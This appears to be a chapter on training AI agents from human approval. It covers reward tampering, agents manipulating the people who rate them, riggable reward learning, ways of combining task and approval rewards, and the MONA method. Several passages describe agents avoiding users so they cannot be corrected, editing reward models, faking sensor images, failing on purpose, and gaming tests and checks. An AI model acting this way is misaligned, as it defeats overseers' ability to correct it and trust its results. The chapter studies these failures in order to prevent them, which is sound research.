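In the advice task, the chatbot's first message changed what the user did, and this raised the user's later rating. An agent that plans further ahead could make a larger investment of this kind. Suppose that influencing a person costs the agent c points once and raises their approval by d at every later step. The benefit is wdγ + wdγ² + wdγ³ + …, so the investment pays when

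$$\frac{w\,d\,\gamma}{1-\gamma} > c.$$

Suppose the plate robot can pause to tell its owner how difficult kitchen work is. The pause loses the robot 1 point of task return, but the owner then lowers their standards and approves of everything 0.1 more. With w = 1 and γ = 0.9, the discounted gain in approval is 0.9, so the robot should skip the speech. The gain rises to 1.9 if γ is 0.95 and 9.9 if γ is 0.99, so in both cases the robot should give the speech. With γ = 0, the gain is zero. A later section covers whether short-sightedness is a good defence.

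Influence that wears off is worth less. If only 90 per cent of the effect survives each step, the left-hand side becomes wdγ/(1 − 0.9γ), which for γ = 0.95 is about 0.66, too small to justify the speech. But if the effect is large, influence can be worthwhile even in a short conversation. The conversations in the advice task had only two turns, so there was just one later rating to improve, and the condition was wdγ > c. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to 10 turns, but did not find much more harm. They attributed this to unstable training, so it is weak evidence that longer planning is safe.

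The inequality also covers honest ways of earning approval. A robot that spends an hour learning where its owner keeps the plates accepts a loss now for more approval later, and so does one that wins the owner's trust by admitting a mistake. A designer who tried to remove every incentive to affect the person's future approval would also remove the incentive to do these things.

### Which version of the model judges the future?

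An agent benefits from changing the person only if the change affects its later rewards. With live feedback it always does, because every later key press comes from the changed person. With an approval model, it depends on whether the developer keeps updating the model. To stay perfect, the model has to track the person's opinions as they change, including any changes the agent caused. A frozen model reflects the opinions the person had when the developer fitted it.

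*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses such designs with causal influence diagrams. These have a square for each of the agent's decisions, a diamond for each reward and a circle for anything else that matters, with arrows from causes to effects. The agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Even with such a path, the agent may not have the incentive.

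The approval model can be drawn as one of the circles in the diagram. If the developer updates it from feedback and uses each new version to compute the next reward, a path runs from the agent's action, through the person's feedback and the updated model, to later rewards. The agent may then get more reward by persuading the person or editing the model. Freezing the model removes the path through feedback, but the developer must also keep the agent from hacking the computer that stores the model and changing it.

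In a third design, the agent uses the current version of the model to score all future plans. After an update it switches to the new version, but until then it ignores scores that a later version might give. The agent therefore has no reason to edit the model to approve of everything, because the current version would not score the result any higher.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function at first rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the error. The agent can also step on two squares that directly change the rewards for rocks and diamonds.

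| Design | What the agent gains by changing the reward | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing, as it can't change the reward | Collects rocks for ever |
| Updated, with each version scoring its own time | Higher scores later | Makes rocks and diamonds both count, then collects both |
| Present version judges, and the agent foresees that updates will change its behaviour | Nothing from higher scores, but it benefits from blocking updates | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
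| Present version judges, and the agent plans as if no update will come | Nothing | Passes the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

The first row follows from the rules of the grid, and Everitt and colleagues work out the others. The frozen agent gains nothing from persuading the user, but the user can't correct it either. In the third row, the agent foresees that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks. The current version counts that as a loss, so it has a reason to keep the user away.

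The last design, an agent that ignores future updates, has no such reason, but it has no reason to seek out corrections either. It learned about diamonds only because the user was on its way. It also won't protect its reward function from accidental damage. The guarantee holds only if the reward function affects nothing except through the agent's actions and scores states of the world rather than its own settings. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore updates in this way, while some forms of SARSA, the algorithm Knox and Stone used in Mountain Car, may anticipate them.

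None of these designs stops the agent from interfering with the model's input. In a second grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its camera image, and the reward function counts them as real. A frozen, perfect model of the user would fail in the same way, because the user would also approve of an image full of diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues analyse a remedy that the AI researcher Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, in which the reward depends on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on the latest image. An agent that had covered its lens with pictures would know that the goal area is empty, so it would earn nothing for the pictures. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent has at some point had an unobstructed view of the diamonds. If the reward function misinterprets some beliefs, the agent can look for ones that the function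 wrongly rewards.

### Agents that choose what to learn

An agent that is still learning what people want can influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The child would get a reward of 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor, each measured by that career's own standard. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother leads to a reward of 10 and asking the father to a reward of 1, so the child can choose its goal while appearing to learn it.

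Now suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, for a total of 9, even though asking the father would be better by both the banker's and the doctor's standards. The same can happen with approval. A chatbot that needs to know what a user wants could ask a neutral question or a leading one, such as "You'd like the short version, wouldn't you?"

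Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy affects which reward function it should expect to learn. For the process to be unriggable, the average

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, E[R \mid h]$$

must be the same for every policy π, where h is a complete history of actions and observations and R is the reward function that the agent learns from it. They trained agents on a small grid version of the example, in which each move cost 0.1. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent never asked. It remained officially undecided, went straight for the money and credited itself with 4.9, although its true reward was −0.1. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent walked over to hear it before collecting the money, and earned 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it could have had by going directly.

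Being unriggable isn't enough, because the agent can still gain by manipulating the learning process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program gets its reward for a white win or a black win, and the program plays the matching side. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward is still equally likely, so the average above doesn't change, but the program will swap them because losing on purpose is easier than winning. The stronger condition is that the learning process be uninfluenceable, meaning that facts outside the agent's control determine the reward function and the agent can only discover them.

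One way to achieve this is to base the reward on a counterfactual. Suppose people tell an agent to maximise whatever reward they write on a note an hour from now. The agent can forge the note. Forging it is useless if they instead tell the agent to maximise the reward they would have written had they never switched it on. For an approval model, this means using the feedback that people would have given if the agent had followed some harmless fixed policy.

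The drawback is that some corrections depend on what the agent does. In the earlier example, the plate robot's direct route passes close to a child, and the owner disapproves after seeing this. If the harmless policy is to stand still, then under that policy the owner would not have seen the robot near the child and would not have objected. Everitt and colleagues warn that a counterfactual agent may ignore such corrections.

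They also describe an agent that treats feedback as evidence about what the person wants. It gains from informative feedback, but not from flattery. But its designer has to specify in advance how feedback relates to what the person wants, including what feedback looks like after tampering. If the designer gets this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction. A strong desire for information could also lead the agent to interrogate people.

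Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A developer who wants to correct the agent later therefore has to accept that the agent will have some incentive to influence the corrections, or find one of the partial compromises that the researchers leave to future work.

### Hibbard and Yudkowsky on human happiness

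Two writers on AI argued about many of these problems long before anyone trained a chatbot on users' reactions. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed giving intelligent machines "unconditional love for all humans". Developers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build what those machines had learned into more powerful machines as basic values, so that the powerful machines were rewarded when humans were happy and punished when they were unhappy. These machines would also learn to predict future happiness and use the predictions as values.

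In May 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a powerful AI could satisfy such a recogniser with "euphoride", presumably a drug that makes people euphoric, or with vast numbers of microscopic mannequins. The design would seem to work until the AI was strong enough to replace people. Hibbard's reply, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), starts from the premise that intelligence is essentially a simulation model of the world.

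The argument resumed in 2006, after Yudkowsky criticised the proposal in a draft book chapter. He asked whether Hibbard's AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces, and compared the idea with a US Army neural network that was meant to recognise tanks but had learned the wrong distinction. Hibbard replied that he had never proposed using that kind of network. He said that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognise human expressions better than people do and would not mistake a molecular picture for a smile. He also pointed to his 2004 design, in which the recogniser keeps learning and the people it currently recognises check whether it is right.

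In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several public mailing lists, Yudkowsky (2006) answered that the problem affects supervised learning in general and that a larger network would make the same mistake. A machine can't make molecular smiles early in its development, so nobody can label them as wrong then. Once it can make them, their number outweighs any frowns from real people. Calling the result foolish means judging it by what the programmers wanted, but the machine follows what they built. He thought the 2004 version had the same flaw.

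In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning with one algorithm. In his view, reinforcement learning is a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, and Yudkowsky made the same separation. The later *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* covers whether machines can learn human values. Hibbard thought the doubts were too pessimistic, because people who spend a long time together learn what the others value, and he expected much more intelligent machines to learn this too.

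Hibbard was right that a good enough recogniser would reject the molecular smiles. But the recogniser that supplies the reward has to be that good before the agent starts to exploit it, and the agent's understanding of what people meant does not by itself correct the reward. The Atari agents that got huge predicted scores from a frozen approval model are a small example of what Yudkowsky feared, although labels collected during training kept the problem under control in those experiments. Yudkowsky's claim that any recogniser would fail is harder to support, because it depends on how learning generalises to cases that nobody has labelled.

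The drug is a stronger objection than the smiles because it doesn't depend on the recogniser making a mistake. People who have taken the drug really are happy, and a perfect recogniser would classify them as happy. Predicting future happiness would count against a drug that wears off and leaves people miserable, but not against one that keeps them content for life.

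## Does a task reward in the sum keep the approval model in check?

When a designer trains an agent on R + wĤ, the task reward, R, limits the damage from mistakes in the approval model, Ĥ, but only if acting on those mistakes would lower the agent's task reward. Designers usually add approval to cover things that R ignores, such as tone or care, and R offers no protection against mistakes about those. Other ways of combining the two signals protect better than a plain sum, though each has drawbacks.

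### How much a small error can cost

Suppose that in every state and for every action, Ĥ is within e of the person's real reaction, H. The reward R + wĤ is then within we of R + wH at every step. For any fixed policy, the two returns differ by at most

$$we + \gamma we + \gamma^2 we + \dots = \frac{we}{1-\gamma}.$$

Now compare the policy that is best for R + wĤ with the one that is best for R + wH. The first may look better than it is by we/(1 − γ), and the second may look worse than it is by the same amount. Training picks the policy that looks better, so the most the agent can lose, measured by R + wH, is

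$$\frac{2we}{1-\gamma}.$$

*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) proves this for any reward and an estimate of it. If training finds a policy that is only nearly optimal, its shortfall must be added.

With w = 0.5 and e = 0.1, the bound is 1 point at γ = 0.9, 2 points at γ = 0.95 and 10 points at γ = 0.99. Loading the plate is worth 10 points, so at γ = 0.99 an error of 0.1 could in principle lose the robot as much as it earns by loading the plate.

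Losses of this order do occur. Let γ be 0.95 and w be 1, and suppose the person neither approves nor disapproves of laps or loading, but the model predicts approval of 0.51 for each lap. Circling forever then appears to be worth 10.2, while loading is worth 10, so the robot circles and loses all 10 points, about half of the 20.4 that the bound allows. The loss could reach 20.4 only if the model also underrated the better policy at every step.

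The bound applies to the loss measured against R + wH, so it does not cover faults in the approval itself, such as a person accepting wrong answers.

### Small on average, large where it matters

Developers rarely know e, the model's largest error anywhere. They usually measure its average error on recorded behaviour, which can be small even when e is large. Suppose a person has judged 10,000 steps, one of which shows the robot opening and closing the dishwasher door for no reason. The model overrates that step by 5 and gets the rest right, so its average error is 0.0005. If the robot then learns to keep opening and closing the door, the model overrates every step by 5.

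*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) expresses this with a factor K, where a policy may make a move up to K times as often as that move appears in the data. If the average error on the data is ε, the average error on the policy's moves is at most Kε. In the door example, K is 10,000. K can be large even when the data is spread evenly over every combination of state, action and next state. For a grid of 30 cells and four actions, it could be as high as 3,600.

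Gleave and colleagues propose a distance between two reward functions that ignores potential-based shaping and scale. Ignoring scale makes sense for an agent trained on Ĥ alone, but in a sum it would hide a serious fault, because a model that doubles every approval has the same effect as doubling w. A designer who uses this distance should therefore use it to compare the sums R + wĤ and R + wH.

The approval model can have errors that don't show up when we train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers place A to B and B to C, but the model ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred place.

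### Mistakes that cost task reward

Suppose some exploit raises predicted approval by G over the whole run and lowers the task return by D. The agent uses the exploit when

$$wG > D.$$

If the model overrates driving into walls, D is large for a robot that has a plate to deliver, so a moderate w is safe. But suppose the model scores dropping the plate into the rack 0.2 higher than lowering it gently, perhaps because the people who judged the recordings could not hear the plate crack. Both actions earn 10 points at the same moment, so D is zero and the robot learns to drop plates at any positive w. A smaller w would only slow the learning.

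Such cases are common with language models. For example, a program that checks the final number in a mathematics answer doesn't check whether the explanation flatters the user.

In some systems, the task reward and the approval model never score the same answer. In *DeepSeek-R1*, rules score answers only to mathematics, coding and logic prompts, while learned models score answers only to general prompts. On a general prompt, the only rewards added to the learned score are for correct format and for keeping to one language, and neither distinguishes a good answer from an overrated one.

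The sizes of the two terms also matter. If the task reward runs from 0 to 1, a failure loses at most 1 point. If the approval model overrates a wrong answer by 11 points, that error outweighs the loss even at w = 0.1.

### A robot trained on both rewards

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) tested the plain sum on a simulated off-road robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The task reward covered progress, collisions, closeness to obstacles and smooth control. The researchers collected 350 human comparisons between pairs of paths, with reasons for each choice, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". They fitted an approval model, froze it and trained the robot on R + wĤ, with both terms normalised.

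At w = 0.2, the robot reached the goal in 77.5 per cent of runs, against 67.5 per cent with the task reward alone. The researchers also compared four ways of fitting the approval model. Three annotators judged the resulting paths without knowing which policy produced them.

| Approval model fitted to | Success, w = 0.1 | Success, w = 0.2 | Chosen by annotators, w = 0.1 | Chosen by annotators, w = 0.2 |
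|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Comparisons, with a penalty on large or jumpy rewards | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| All of these | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

The task reward was the same in every row, but the annotators still rejected most of the first model's paths. That model also did not increase success over the task reward alone. Doubling the weight improved both measures only in the third row.

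The study is small, with 30 runs per policy over four scenes. The robot also had little chance to find an exploit, because the approval model's only inputs were selected features such as progress and distance to the nearest obstacle. The results support adding approval when it mostly favors the same behavior as the task reward. For example, a preference for clearance and a penalty for collisions both favor keeping away from obstacles. The results don't show what happens when a stronger agent searches for the model's mistakes.

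### Caps and constraints

Nayak and colleagues' model penalizes large rewards, which acts as a soft cap. With a hard cap that keeps Ĥ between −c and c at every step, the agent is guaranteed to lose at most 2wc/(1 − γ) of task return. This follows from the argument behind the error bound if the whole approval term is treated as an error in R. The guarantee is weak for a far-sighted agent, whose γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.95, limiting the loss to 1 point requires wc ≤ 0.025, which leaves approval almost no influence.

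A cap on total approval is more useful. Suppose the designer counts discounted approval only until it reaches C for the episode, and never lets the total fall below zero. No policy can then earn more than wC from approval, so the agent gives up at most wC of task return. If C = 5, w = 1 and the person approves equally of laps and loading, circling forever is worth 5 instead of 20, and loading is worth 11. The agent must track how much approval it has earned, because the value of the next unit depends on it.

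Capping the influence of approval limits a person's corrections as well as the approval model's mistakes. The detour around the child lowers the robot's task return by 1.5 points, so if the designer limits the influence of approval to 1 point, the person can't get the robot to take the detour. The cap also does nothing to prevent the dropped plates, because dropping them doesn't reduce the task reward.

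Instead of choosing a weight, the designer can set a constraint, such as getting as much approval as possible while keeping the task return at 9 or above. If the robot drives two laps and then loads, it earns a task return of 9.03 and 2.85 of approval. A third lap would lower the task return to 8.57. The robot still wastes time, but the designer decided in advance how much to allow. No choice of weight would single out this compromise.

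The constraint can also be placed on approval, so that the agent maximises task return once approval reaches a set level. At a level of 1, the robot loads the plate at once, because further approval adds nothing. In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed a similar method for language models. They trained with several learned rewards and adjusted the weight on each during training, to try to keep it below the point where a higher score stopped meaning a better answer. Developers need some other measure of quality to find that point, just as they do to decide when to stop training.

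### Scaling each term separately

Recent work on language models often uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that scaling the total within a group loses information when the reward is a sum. Suppose a model writes two answers, and two checks each score every answer 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, the signals are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the signals are the same, although the second answer passed both checks. Their method, GDPO, scales each reward within the group, then adds the results and rescales the sums across the whole batch. Before the batch rescaling,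 the second case gives −1.41 and 1.41.

In a test on calling software tools, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO over five runs. It used the correct format 80.7 per cent of the time with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. When the researchers kept the plain sum but did not divide by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format. *LightningRL* (2026), which trains language models to write several words in parallel, reports that training without separate scaling was noisier and reached a lower peak.

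These experiments used rewards that a program can check. With a learned approval model, separate scaling can make things worse, because it magnifies small differences. Suppose a model writes four answers, w is 1, and Ĥ scores a flattering wrong answer slightly above the others.

| Answer | Task check | Predicted approval | Signal, scaled as a sum | Signal, scaled separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
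| Right | 1 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| Right | 1 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| Wrong, plain | 0 | 0.50 | −0.90 | −1.37 |
| Wrong, flattering | 0 | 0.54 | −0.83 | 0.63 |

The flattering answer scores 0.96 below the right answers in the plain sum, but it is reinforced most when the two rewards are scaled separately. The scaled result would be the same if its lead in approval were only 0.0004. A weight on approval below 0.87 ranks the right answers first again, but that threshold depends on the group. With 16 answers, half of them right and one wrong answer slightly favoured, it drops to 0.48.

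*BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that answers with equal weighted totals can get different signals under separate scaling, and treats this as an advantage because it preserves detail about trade-offs. However, the agent is then no longer simply maximising R + wĤ, so the error bound for that sum doesn't apply. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that separate scaling is still a hidden form of weighting, in which conflicting rewards can interfere with each other.

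### Approval only for work that passes

A gate lets approval count only when the answer passes the task check:

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} R + w\hat H & \text{if } R \ge t,\\ R & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the four-answer example, the flattering answer fails the check, so it gets no reward for its flattery. Both right answers then get a signal of 1.73 and both wrong ones get −1.73, even with separate scaling.

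Liu and colleagues tested a gate on a reward for short answers instead of approval. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. They first tried to prioritize correctness by lowering the weight on length. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit, and only 0.25 had a clear effect. They then gave the length reward only for correct answers. The table shows the results on AIME, a hard competition exam.

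| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Plain sum, GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Plain sum, GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Gate, GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Gate, GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

A gate, which counts approval only when the answer is right, can succeed where a lower weight on approval fails. Suppose a long attempt at a hard problem is right 30 per cent of the time and a short one 10 per cent, and the approval model scores the short attempt 1 and the long one 0. If approval has weight w, a plain sum gives the short attempt an expected reward of 0.1 + w and the long one 0.3, so the long attempt does better only if w is below 0.2. With a gate, the short attempt's expected reward is 0.1 × (1 + w), so the long one does better for any w below 2.

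The gain from the gate is less certain than it looks in the table. The exam has 30 problems, so the 4.6-point difference between the two GDPO rows is only one to two problems. On the four other tests, the gate changed GDPO's accuracy by −0.4 to +1.9 points.

A gate used with an approval model stops a pleasing wrong answer from scoring higher than a right one. The approval model still ranks the answers that pass, so the robot would go on dropping plates. Negative approval scores can also make a correct answer score lower than a failed one. If w is 0.5 and Ĥ gives a correct answer −3, that answer earns −0.5 in total, while a failed one earns 0. The model can then learn to fail on purpose, much as Cursor's Composer learned to make invalid tool calls. Shifting the approval scores so that none is negative removes this incentive.

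A gate also strengthens the incentive to exploit the check, since passing it unlocks a second reward. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often language models exploit flaws in tasks that involve tools. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, did so in 12 to 16 per cent of cases. The rate was 0.4 to 0.8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model but learned mainly from examples. All of their later training differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause, but pairs of models from OpenAI and Google differed in the same direction. A designer who relies on R to constrain Ĥ should therefore test R for loopholes too.

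### Late, brief and narrow

*DeepSeek-R1* describes other precautions besides using the learned preference rewards only briefly and late in training. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, not the reasoning before it. The preferred and rejected answers in its 66,000 training pairs were similar in length, so length was a poor cue to which answer was preferred. The safety model scored the whole response, because harmful content could appear anywhere in it.

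The small number of steps probably limited optimisation more than the KL penalty did. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, the penalty's coefficient β was only 0.001, and the team replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore discouraged recent drift but did not limit how far the model could move from its starting point over time. The second stage kept most of these settings.

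DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that this approach avoids the problem without solving it. For tasks without a reliable check, such as writing, they used human annotation to create examples for the model to imitate and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. They describe longer training on such tasks as an open challenge.

### Repairing the task reward

Caps, constraints and gates all treat R as trustworthy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a task reward that its designer got wrong. They keep it and learn a correction g from human preferences, so that the agent trains on R + g. The method repeats three steps:

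1. Train the agent on R + g, with g starting at zero.
2. Ask a person to compare the agent's runs with runs of a reference policy, such as a controller already in use.
3. Refit g to all the comparisons so far.

The Bradley-Terry formula is applied to the totals of R + g, so g comes out in the same units as R and the designer has no approval weight to choose. Two extra terms keep the correction small. Fitting minimises

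$$L_{\text{pref}}(R+g) + \lambda_1\, \underset{R \text{ agrees}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2\, \underset{R \text{ disagrees}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big],$$

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the two runs, g(τ) is the total correction over a run, and τ_better is the run the person preferred. Where R already ranks a pair as the person does, the second term pulls g towards zero. Where R ranks the pair wrongly, the third term protects the preferred run, so that most of the correction falls on the other one.

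In the plate robot example, R and the person both rank loading above circling, so the correction leaves both alone and general goodwill can't enter it. But R ranks the route past the child above the detour, while the person prefers the detour. The smallest correction that fixes this takes a little over 1.5 points off the route past the child. Both λ₁ and λ₂ shrink over time, in case R has other kinds of errors.

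The researchers tested the method in four simulations where the task reward had known flaws. In one, a reward for average speed led automated cars to block a motorway slip road so that nobody else could merge. In another, a reward that gave heavy weight to the cost of treatment led an insulin controller to put low cost ahead of the patient's health. After two rounds of comparisons, the repaired reward produced much better behaviour than every other method in three simulations and matched the best of them in the traffic simulation. The other methods included learning a reward from scratch and learning a correction without the extra terms.

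They also prove that once the agent's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free preferences of a particular kind. In the experiments, the comparisons came from a program that knew the true reward, with some random noise, rather than from people. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made results worse, so even a corrected sum can be overoptimised. The evidence is still encouraging for a designer whose task reward is mostly right, because learning a few corrections takes fewer comparisons than learning a whole approval model.

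### Letting users choose among measurements

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent reinforcement-learning researchers, suggested a different division of labour in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. The agent would earn its reward from measurements of the world, and feedback from the user would decide which measurements count. For someone who wants to get fitter, these might include heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. Silver and Sutton have a neural network in mind, but a weighted sum gives the idea:

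$$R_\theta = \theta_1 m_1 + \theta_2 m_2 + \dots + \theta_n m_n,$$

where the m's are measurements and the system adjusts the θ's to keep the user satisfied. If the user complains of exhaustion, the weight on steps goes down and the weight on sleep goes up. Silver and Sutton see a safety benefit in this, since people who become worried can have the reward changed before the agent does great harm.

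This arrangement puts less pressure on the approval model than R + wĤ does, because the approval model occasionally sets a few numbers instead of scoring every action. The agent now puts its full effort into raising the measurements, and it may find ways to exploit them, such as shaking a step counter to increase the count.

Byrnes objected in 2025 that even a sophisticated system for choosing a reward doesn't help if every available reward is dangerous. He imagines a space of possible rewards with a hundred adjustable dimensions, where every point leads a powerful agent to dangerous behaviour, and calls it a "100-dimensional snake pit". In the fitness example, an agent that controls the user's watch can report any heart rate, sleep or step count, and no choice of θ makes honest readings earn more reward than false ones.

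The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on the claim that the set contains no safe reward. Byrnes bases that claim on his disputed argument, from the previous section, that rewards of this kind favour undetected lies. He accepts adjustable rewards in principle, and grants that even a good design may have settings that researchers can find only by trial and error, much as people differ in the strength of their innate drives. But he insists that researchers first find a family of rewards with some good members.

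How much the objection matters depends on what the agent can do before anyone reacts. If a fitness assistant pushes the step count too hard, its user complains and the weights change. Byrnes points out that such correction comes too late if the agent's first bad plan is to copy itself elsewhere or edit its own reward function.

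## Does it help to stop the agent planning ahead for approval?

An agent that considers only the approval for its next action has no reason to work now for easier approval later. The person judging the action can still think about its long-term effects, so the agent can learn a long plan if the judge understands why each step is useful. In small experiments, this kind of training prevented several forms of reward hacking that ordinary training produced. It does not prevent hacks that take only one step, and the agent's plans can only be as far-sighted as the judge.

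### Leaving the future to the judge

TAMER, the 2009 method for learning from key presses, already avoids planning ahead for approval. It chooses actions only by their predicted immediate approval and relies on the trainer to consider long-term effects. This also keeps it out of the positive circuits that trapped far-sighted agents.

Stopping the agent from planning ahead for approval also removes its incentive to change the judge. A far-sighted plate robot could gain from giving its owner a speech that lowered their standards. A short-sighted robot compares only the owner's approval of giving the speech with their approval of driving to the dishwasher. If these are 0.2 and 0.8, the robot drives, however much the speech would have lowered the owner's standards.

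### Christiano's approval-directed agents

In 2014 Paul Christiano, later the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons, proposed the same principle for much more capable systems. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes his proposal using an overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh never has to carry out this deliberation, and in it he can spend hours on each decision and use assistants and powerful computers. A TAMER agent instead predicts the presses a trainer would make on the spot.

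Christiano's main reason is that mistakes should do less damage. An agent with a wrongly specified goal works against its users and has a motive to hide the problem. If Hugh rates Arthur's actions carelessly, Arthur just acts carelessly, and Hugh will probably notice. Developers also don't have to settle the agent's goals permanently, because Hugh can judge an unforeseen situation when it arises. And Arthur can help Hugh oversee a more capable successor.

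The drawback is that Arthur acts only on what looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of his decisions. In chess, for example, he plays the moves Hugh thinks are good. Christiano suggests that Hugh could rate smaller decisions, such as which lines of play to explore, and that many well-judged small decisions could add up to better play than Hugh's.

The scale of the ratings matters too. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and any other 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano recommends ratings that reflect how bad each outcome is. If Hugh rates an unnecessary detour 0.995, the detour's expected rating rises to about 0.995, so Arthur takes it.

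Christiano was cautiously optimistic that such agents could be useful without an extremely powerful overseer, and that they could learn what approval means from examples. He was less sure that developers could keep goals out of the agent's inner workings. Arthur might pursue goals of his own to predict Hugh better, or might search for actions that Hugh overrates. Christiano proposed making Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed too, so that Arthur would reason only in ways Hugh would endorse, but he did not show how to build this.

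### MONA's training signal

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method and tested it. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Unlike TAMER, it keeps the task reward, R, and adds approval with a weight of 1. Ordinary training on both rewards favours the action that maximises

$$R(s,a) + \hat H(s,a) + \gamma\, E[V(s')],$$

where V(s′) is the return the agent can expect from the next state onwards. MONA drops the last term:

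$$R(s,a) + \hat H(s,a).$$

Here Ĥ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. It can come from a person, a hand-written rule or a learned model, but it must not depend on what happened after the action. To train a neural network this way, developers treat each step of a run as a separate episode. The reward for step 5 then doesn't affect how strongly training encourages the action taken at step 4.

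If the overseer's estimate is exactly right, the agent loses nothing. For the plate robot, R + Ĥ then equals the true action value, which is 8.1 for driving to the dishwasher and 6.6 for putting the plate down first. The robot therefore drives. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that an agent can improve on an imperfect expert. Suppose the overseer would put the plate down half the time, for a return of about 6.8, and correctly estimates the value of each next state under that habit. Driving still has the higher estimate every time, so the robot earns 8.1.

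### Why setting up a hack stops paying

A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that achieve nothing unless the agent takes both, such as disabling an alarm and then stealing. Suppose the set-up step earns d less in immediate reward and approval than the sensible step, but raises the value of what follows by G. Ordinary training favours the set-up when

$$\gamma G > d.$$

MONA favours the set-up only if d is negative, meaning the set-up itself scores better than the sensible step, whatever the value of G. With γ = 0.95 and d = 1, ordinary training favours the set-up if the hack gains more than about 1.05 points, while MONA does not favour it even if the hack gains a million.

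The overseer therefore only has to find the set-up step a little odd and rate it below a step that makes sense, without needing to recognise the hack. Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this with causal influence diagrams, which Everitt and colleagues used to study reward tampering. When a MONA agent acts, it has an incentive to control its current reward and approval, but not any later state or reward.

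Stopping the agent from planning ahead removes its incentive to set up a later hack, but doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The set-up step may still score well for other reasons, or a language model may have learned to cheat in earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues expect agents to be much less likely to find a hack by accident than by optimising for it. They also give an example in which looking one step ahead earns 91 points and looking two steps ahead loses 91, so a longer horizon doesn't always bring a higher return.

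### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues built three tasks in which cheating takes more than one step. In each task, the ordinary agents and the MONA agents received the same rewards and differed only in their horizon.

| Task | The multi-step hack | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write tests that any program can pass | Learned the hack | Wrote broader tests and better programs |
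| Summarise a loan application, then decide from the summary | Hide the applicant's nationality in the summary | Learned the hack | Decided without using nationality |
| Push one box into a hole | Block the camera, then push in two boxes | Learned the hack | Pushed in one box |

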